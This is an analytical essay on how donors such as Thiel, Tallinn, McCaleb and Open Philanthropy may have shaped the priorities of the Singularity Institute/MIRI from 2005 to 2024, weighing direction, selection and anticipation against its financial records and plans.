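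Money can shape priorities in three ways. Donors may direct the work by attaching conditions to their gifts or voting on a board. They may give only to people who already do work they like. Staff may also choose projects they expect donors to pay for, even though no donor has asked for them.

If donors directed the work, that should leave the clearest traces, such as a condition, a request or a vote dated before the change. The best evidence would be staff doing something they had argued against. If donors selected work they already liked, the work would come before the gift, and donors would come and go as the work changed. The work would also come first if staff anticipated what donors wanted, so dates can count against direction but can't distinguish selection from anticipation. Distinguishing them requires a record of the staff's reasons, preferably from the time.

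Donors can change a field by selecting whom to fund, without giving any orders. If they support one group and ignore nine others, the field will end up reflecting their tastes even if the surviving group never changed its mind. The other nine will probably leave few records.

### Silicon Valley and the first Summit

The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area on 2 February 2005, according to Timelines Wiki. Thiel's first matching challenge began more than ten months later, on 20 December, so he did not pay for the move unless he gave or promised money earlier.

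The institute may still have moved in the hope of finding someone like him. Brian Atkins lived in Atlanta, which is probably why the institute was there, and he and Sabine had stopped giving in 2002. In 2004 the institute was struggling to raise $20,000 for Yudkowsky's salary, so it had good reason to move to a place with many rich people interested in technology. The wiki's explanation is that it wanted to be near technology companies and research institutions, but this seems to be an interpretation rather than a statement by the staff. The Bay Area was also an obvious place to look for programmers, whom Yudkowsky had said the institute needed in an April 2003 update, so the move alone doesn't show that it was looking for donors.

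The case that Thiel influenced the Singularity Summit is stronger. His match ended in February 2006, just after he joined the institute's board of advisers, and the first Summit took place at Stanford that year. According to Reinhart's *SIAI*, the institute founded it in cooperation with Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose books had popularised the Singularity. In 2000 Atkins had treated conferences as a job for others. The institute could hardly have afforded one before its large donors arrived. The second Summit cost $101,577, more than the institute's reserves at the end of 2005 if Reinhart's correction of the accounts is right.

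The institute had begun to seek a public audience before Thiel became involved. It appointed Tyler Emerson as executive director in March 2004 and an advocacy director a month later. In 2004 and 2005 it sponsored conferences of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, the second in Caracas. In 2005 it gave talks at Stanford and to two groups interested in extending life. Emerson was already taking the institute in this direction, so Thiel's money most likely let it hold a conference sooner and on a larger scale. Thiel may also have suggested the conference, but nobody seems to have published the letters or minutes that would settle this.

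In 2007 the institute reworded its purpose and dropped the creation of a Friendly AI. This went against what Thiel later said he had wanted, which suggests that he wasn't directing the work.

### The fellows and the Persistent Problems Group

The visiting fellows' programme may be a case of anticipation, because staff told Karnofsky in 2011 that it had almost paid for itself in donations. They described it mostly as a way to bring interesting people into contact with the institute for a few months. The fellows also researched how to model a friendly AI, a theory of rational choice called updateless decision theory, and why humans see no sign of other civilisations in space.

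The claim that the programme almost paid for itself through donations is hard to believe if it refers to a single year. A full year of the programme cost about $180,000, which is 24 per cent of the donations the institute reported for 2010, or 36 per cent if Thiel's $250,000 is left out. The fellows and the people they attracted would have had to give nearly 36 per cent of all donations other than Thiel's. The staff may have been counting gifts over several years, or the programme may have been smaller for part of 2010.

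Some of the money probably came from people who took part in the institute's research. Reinhart's list of papers by the fellows in 2009 names Rolf Nelson, Henrik Jonsson and Nick Tarleton as co-authors. According to MIRI, Nelson has given $21,810 over the years, Jonsson $54,524 and Tarleton $19,559. Marcello Herreshoff, who worked on AI with Yudkowsky, has given $49,110. It makes little sense to ask whether donors like these influenced the researchers, since they were both. But their gifts total about $145,000, only 9 per cent of what the Thiel Foundation has given.

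In February 2011 staff were about to replace the programme with a summer course in rationality. Jasen Murray, who ran it, resigned at the end of that summer, as Muehlhauser explained in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*. The planned replacement is evidence against anticipation, because staff who kept the programme going for the donations would have been slow to close it. The evidence is weak because the programme almost paid for itself but still lost a little money, and the institute may have expected the summer course to attract donors too.

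The Persistent Problems Group was the idea of Michael Vassar, the institute's president. Murray understood it to be more ambitious than a panel of experts reading the literature on diet, because it would also run experiments. Well-known experts would help part-time, and promising young scientists would work full-time, free from teaching and grant applications.

Six months later the Singularity Institute published its strategic plan, with an introductory letter from Vassar. The plan does not mention the group. Vassar later co-founded MetaMed, a company that searched the medical literature on behalf of individual patients, and Thiel put money into it.

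This looks most like selection. Thiel had supported an institute with Vassar as its president, and then supported Vassar's company, MetaMed, which applied a similar idea to medicine. If he had wanted the institute to do this sort of work, he could have offered a gift restricted to that work in 2011, and the institute would have found a gift of that size hard to refuse. There is no sign that he did, or that Vassar asked him to. The comparison is imperfect because MetaMed was a business. Thiel could hope to profit from it, so his investment is weaker evidence of his tastes as a philanthropist.

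### Donors on the board

Donors who sit on an organisation's board can help direct it without attaching conditions to their gifts, because the board approves the budget and appoints the director. According to the 2011 Less Wrong comment, three major recent donors sat on the institute's board with Vassar and Yudkowsky. This claim matters more than most about donor influence because, if it is right, donors had a majority on the board.

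The tax data neither confirm nor contradict the commenter's description. ProPublica's summaries name no directors for 2010 to 2013. For 2014 they list Yudkowsky, Vassar, Edwin Evans, Kevin Fischer and Matthew Fallshaw. This fits the commenter's account of a board made up of Vassar, Yudkowsky and three others, but of those three only Evans certainly counts as a major donor. Fischer had backed two matching challenges, but MIRI lists him at only $21,230, or $26,230 if a second entry under almost the same name is also his. Fallshaw is not on MIRI's list, which leaves out donors who prefer not to be named. The board may have changed since 2011, or the commenter may have used "major donor" loosely.

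The strategic plan of August 2011 also set a goal of five independent directors. It doesn't define "independent", but charities generally use the word for directors who receive no pay from the organisation and do no business with it. In 2014 four of MIRI's five directors were unpaid, so it was one short of the goal. A large donor can easily meet this definition, so having more independent directors would not have reduced donors' power.

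The largest donors did not sit on MIRI's board, at least in later years. ProPublica's lists of board members for 2014 to 2024 never include Thiel, Tallinn or McCaleb, who together gave more than half of MIRI's income in 2013–14. Evans was on the board throughout and chaired it until at least 2022. During that time MIRI published its research openly, decided in 2018 to keep most of it private, and then took up public advocacy and AI policy. It is more likely that Evans usually deferred to the staff than that he directed the work and changed his mind each time they did.

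The donors on the board around 2011 may have had more influence. Muehlhauser became executive director that year, an appointment a board normally makes, and much of what changed over the next two years followed from having him in charge. Only the board's minutes could show whether the donors chose him because he shared their view of where the institute should go or because he was competent and already there.

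### The turn to research

Between August 2011 and early 2013, the institute separated from CFAR, sold the Summit and turned to technical research. The August 2011 plan records what staff intended, so it can be compared with what they did.

The institute had planned the separation. It wrote that it had an opportunity to hand over rationality training to another organisation nine months before it announced CFAR, and before Karnofsky criticised it for spending too much time on such things. In its review of 2013, MIRI wrote that some donors who had cared mainly about rationality then switched to CFAR "as planned". So the staff had expected donors to divide according to their interests, and had made this selection easier by setting up two organisations for them to choose from.

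The institute's plan called for the Summit to continue, and to expand abroad if it could do so profitably. Staff had listed the conference among their top priorities, partly because it raised funds, but they sold it sixteen months later. The sale is only weak evidence against the idea that they chose activities for the money, because an institute that cared only about money might well have sold too. The Summit's ticket sales and sponsorship brought in little more than it cost to run, and the sale raised about $330,000 if the institute's gain on selling assets in 2012 came mostly from the Summit.

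The donors seem to have accepted the change. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) asked supporters to help the institute move from a "movement-building phase" into a research phase, and named the eight people who were putting up $115,000 in matching funds. Six of them, including Evans, Fischer and Robert Zahra, had also backed the summer 2011 drive, which raised money for research and for that year's Summit. The institute was giving up that conference by December 2012, and the six donors still supported it. Either they had no strong preference between research and the conference, or they trusted the staff to decide.

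Thiel's giving hardly changed either. He gave $250,000 in about 2010, when the institute still ran the Summit and housed fellows, and the same amount in 2013–14, after it had dropped both. MIRI's review of 2014 lists another $250,000 from his foundation, of which $100,000 was for that winter's matching challenge. MIRI's two reviews overlap by two months, so some of the remaining $150,000 may have been a late payment for the previous winter's match. These amounts don't suggest that he used the size of his gifts to reward or punish changes in the programme.

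The best evidence about the effect of extra money is the list of what staff said they would do if fundraising rose by $500,000 and stayed there. Donations did rise by $573,345, from $664,211 in 2011 to $1,237,556 in 2014.

| Plan for an extra $500,000 (August 2011) | MIRI's activities in 2014 |
|---|---|
| Hire two more full-time researchers | Hired Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares in April |
| Run a summer programme for students who excel at mathematics or computing | Co-sponsored SPARC, a camp for mathematically talented young people |
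| Offer large cash prizes for solving problems | None mentioned in its review |
| Take in professors during their sabbaticals | Hosted at least eight visiting researchers for days or weeks at a time |
| Hold workshops | Held one research workshop and started a programme of local study groups, with 14 active by early 2015 |

In most cases the new money paid for much the same things staff had wanted three years earlier, although the match is not exact and MIRI had other reasons for each of these activities. If new donors had been directing the work, their money should have produced something different. Muehlhauser wrote that McCaleb's large gift let the research programme "jump forward more quickly" than he had planned. MIRI dates its focus on technical research to early 2013, well before that gift, so McCaleb sped up the change but did not set its direction.

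The one clear example of donors directing the work is from 2014, when MIRI was deliberately cutting its strategic research (work on forecasting and on how events might unfold). It kept contributing to AI Impacts because it had money earmarked for that project, and said it would do such work only if it came with earmarked funding and took little effort to manage. Without the earmark, MIRI would probably have written fewer articles for AI Impacts, which were a small part of its work.

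Anticipation of donors' reactions is better documented, because the institute's staff wrote down some of their reasoning in a 2011 plan. The explanation of each of the plan's four top priorities mentions fundraising or donors. Staff expected published research to make the institute more credible and so help it raise funds. Outreach would diversify its income and cultivate the rationality community, which the plan called a "critical source of funding and talent". Better management would improve its dealings with donors, and the Summit raised money directly. The plan also gave other reasons for these priorities, and any charity has to think about its income, but the expected reaction of donors very likely had some influence on the list.

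The institute tried to look like a charity that careful donors would support. It planned to follow the guidelines of Charity Navigator, which rates American charities, and to publish policies on conflicts of interest, whistleblowers, records, privacy and officers' pay. MIRI now has all five policies on its website, along with accountants' reviews for 2012 to 2015 and full audits, which are stricter, from 2016 on.

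MIRI had its first audit because of California law, which requires audited accounts from charities with annual revenue of $2 million or more. MIRI's revenue first passed that level in 2016. Open Philanthropy also made its first grant to MIRI that year, but the timing was a coincidence and doesn't show that the new funder demanded an audit.

Reinhart provides another small test of donor influence, because he published what he wanted from the institute before he became a donor. In *SIAI* he advised it to move somewhere cheaper, save more, itemise its programme costs and update supporters more often on its researchers' work. The institute stayed in the Bay Area, and according to Timelines Wiki it considered leaving in 2020 and again decided to stay. It did build up its savings and publish long yearly reviews, though it had plenty of other reasons to do both. Reinhart later gave about $50,000,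 so he evidently did not make his support depend on the move.

By 2014 MIRI was willing to give up some donations for the sake of research. It dropped its push to raise $1.7 million soon after announcing it and spent the time recruiting researchers instead. It also cut back its outreach, although most of its donors had come through outreach. With almost $1.8 million in the bank, it could afford to do this. The risk would have been much greater in 2011, when it had eight months' reserves.

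### The case that donors formed the field

Some critics think rich technologists have influenced more than individual programmes. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that the goal of building general AI, including supposedly safe general AI, comes from a family of ideologies rooted in twentieth-century eugenics. They also argue that nobody can properly test the safety of a system with no defined task, and that researchers should build systems for particular uses instead. The science writer Adam Becker argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that Silicon Valley's billionaires promote visions of superintelligence and life in space that have little scientific support and serve their own interests.

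The Singularity Institute's funding history gives this criticism a good deal of support. Most of its large donors had made their fortunes or reputations in software. The institute told them that software would decide the future of humanity, that most experts had failed to notice the danger, and that a few very clever people could avert it. This message would appeal more to a successful programmer than to, say, a trade unionist or a civil servant. The work that followed was mathematics and philosophy. The institute's 2011 plan contains no proposals for regulating AI companies, and its most famous donor thought that only a totalitarian government could stop dangerous technology.

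Donors' preferences could decide which ideas got an organisation without any donor giving instructions. People who thought the main danger of AI was surveillance, discrimination or job losses had no Thiel to match their supporters' gifts, so to start an institute in 2006 they would have had to find the money elsewhere. Critics would be right about this influence even if the institute Thiel funded sincerely said that no donor had ever told it what to think.

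One argument against donor influence is that the ideas came before the money. Yudkowsky wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996, aged 17, nine years before Thiel's first match. The institute's main research question also stayed the same through several changes of donor. In 2000, when the Atkinses were funding the institute, Yudkowsky was writing about how an AI could improve itself without losing its original goals. In 2011, staff told Karnofsky that one of their main questions was how to build something that could keep modifying its own code without changing its overall goal.

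MIRI was still working on this question in 2013, when one of its papers dealt with the "Löbian obstacle". Suppose an AI will replace itself with a new version only if it can prove that the new version's conclusions will be correct. If both versions reason with the same axioms, the AI generally can't prove this, because a theorem in logic shows that a consistent system of that kind cannot prove its own reliability. The AI therefore could not approve even an exact copy of itself. It seems unlikely that a donor asked for work on this problem.

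This is a good reply to the claim that donors dictated the research, but a weaker one to Gebru and Torres, who write mainly about an ideology that founders and funders shared. Atkins and Yudkowsky met on a mailing list for Extropians, and Thiel supported research on ageing as well as AI. Donors did not have to change anyone's mind, which fits this account quite well.

The donors' own stories are a better objection. Tallinn came to the institute through Yudkowsky's blog posts, as did 21 of the roughly 35 larger donors who answered MIRI's survey. Yudkowsky had planned to write about rationality since at least April 2003, when he mentioned a book on the subject as a way to attract talent. Many of these people became donors because of the writing, which partly shaped their tastes. There is no record of this happening with Thiel, and readers who were already comfortable with technology may have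 been the easiest to persuade. Still, the donors cannot fully explain what the institute believed.

FHI also took up AI without a donor asking it to. Martin's money was for research on the future in general, and Bostrom turned to AI when one chapter of a book outgrew the rest. The European Union, which paid for work on human enhancement, had the clearest influence of any funder on FHI's early topics. A field that relied on public grants would also have had biases, though different ones.

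The critics' claim about selection is the hardest to test because it concerns organisations that never existed, and the records of MIRI and FHI can't show how many there might have been.

### After 2013

In January 2015 Elon Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new group co-founded by Tallinn, to fund research on keeping AI beneficial. This was about twice the total donations in MIRI's tax returns for 2010 to 2014, about $5.0 million. The institute distributed money through grants to researchers, so Musk did not choose the projects himself. MIRI lists $412,252 in total from the institute, which is at most about 4 per cent of Musk's gift. Most of the new money went elsewhere, so MIRI's accounts are an even poorer guide to the field after 2015 than before.

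They do show what happened to one organisation when institutional philanthropy arrived.

| Year | Donations | Spending | Net assets at year end | Large known sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,002 | $644,669 | $439,831 | Thiel, $250,000 |
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | $702,093 | $1,778,189 | McCaleb, about $525,000 |
| 2016 | $2,277,661 | $1,764,736 | $3,103,359 | Open Philanthropy, $500,000 |
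| 2017 | $5,846,451 | $2,123,167 | $7,646,931 | Open Philanthropy, $3.75 million grant; cryptocurrency donors |
| 2020 | $7,629,217 | $7,715,556 | $9,558,726 | Open Philanthropy, $7.7 million over two years |
| 2021 | $25,771,321 | $6,805,494 | $29,612,703 | Cryptocurrency donors |
| 2024 | $595,907 | $6,508,701 | $15,242,215 | — |

Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI was for general support, so MIRI could spend it as it liked. Karnofsky, who had advised donors in 2012 not to fund MIRI, was by then running Open Philanthropy. MIRI had made many of the organisational changes he wanted. It had tighter financial controls and more published research, and it no longer ran a conference or taught rationality. It kept its approach to AI safety, which he had also criticised, so if staff were anticipating a grant, this changed how they ran the organisation but not their view of the problem.

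The first grant made up 22 per cent of MIRI's donations for 2016, a smaller share than Thiel's in 2010. By 2020 MIRI depended more on its largest donor. The $7.7 million grant is bigger than all the donations MIRI reported that year, so MIRI must have spread it over more than one year's accounts. Half of the grant, $3.85 million, equals 50 per cent of the year's donations. Without that $3.85 million, MIRI's other donors would have covered only about half of its spending, whereas in 2013–14 MIRI could have lost its three largest donors and still nearly covered its spending.

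MIRI had fifteen months of reserves at the end of 2020, and a two-year grant is safer than a gift that a director has to seek again every winter. Open Philanthropy also employed people to investigate grants, so its support was less likely to end without warning because one person changed their mind. But an institution that judges a whole field can influence many groups at once, because staff at several organisations who hope for its grants may all start to anticipate its preferences.

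A few very rich people still funded the new institutions. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has given MIRI $3,372,000, distributes mostly Tallinn's money. MIRI lists another $1,631,447 under his own name, and adding the fund's gifts would roughly triple that to about $5 million.

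Open Philanthropy has given MIRI $15.9 million in total, almost ten times as much as the Thiel Foundation and equal to about 29 per cent of the $55 million in donations that MIRI reported from 2016 to 2024. That share is large but not dominant, mainly because people involved in cryptocurrency also gave large sums. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum network, has given $5.4 million. An older list of MIRI's largest donors, apparently in order of size, puts Open Philanthropy second to an anonymous investor in Ethereum's currency who gave in 2018 and 2021. Open Philanthropy's grants of 2016, 2017 and 2020 alone came to $11.95 million, so the investor presumably gave more than that. Because MIRI received only $5.5 million in donations in 2018, at least $6.4 million of the investor's money would have arrived in 2021, a quarter of that year's donations.

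MIRI still depended on a few sources after institutions began funding it. It relied first on the Atkinses, then on Thiel, then on a group including McCaleb and Tallinn, and then on Open Philanthropy and people who had made money from Ethereum. The later donors were more numerous and gave more, but losing one could still have cost MIRI much of its budget in a given year.

The gifts of 2021 made MIRI more independent of its donors than it had ever been. From 2022 to 2024, new donations covered 18 per cent of its spending. In 2024 it received less than it had in 2010, while spending ten times as much. It still had 28 months of reserves. In these years it moved away from technical research. Yudkowsky campaigned for a halt to advanced AI, and in 2024 MIRI set up a team to work on how governments could control the technology.

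Yudkowsky would probably have turned to regulation even without MIRI's reserves. Language models such as ChatGPT had made powerful AI look much closer, and he had come to believe that the technical problem would not be solved in time. A critic could still say that MIRI changed course once it no longer needed to please technologists, and the reserves did let it make the change without first finding donors who agreed with it.
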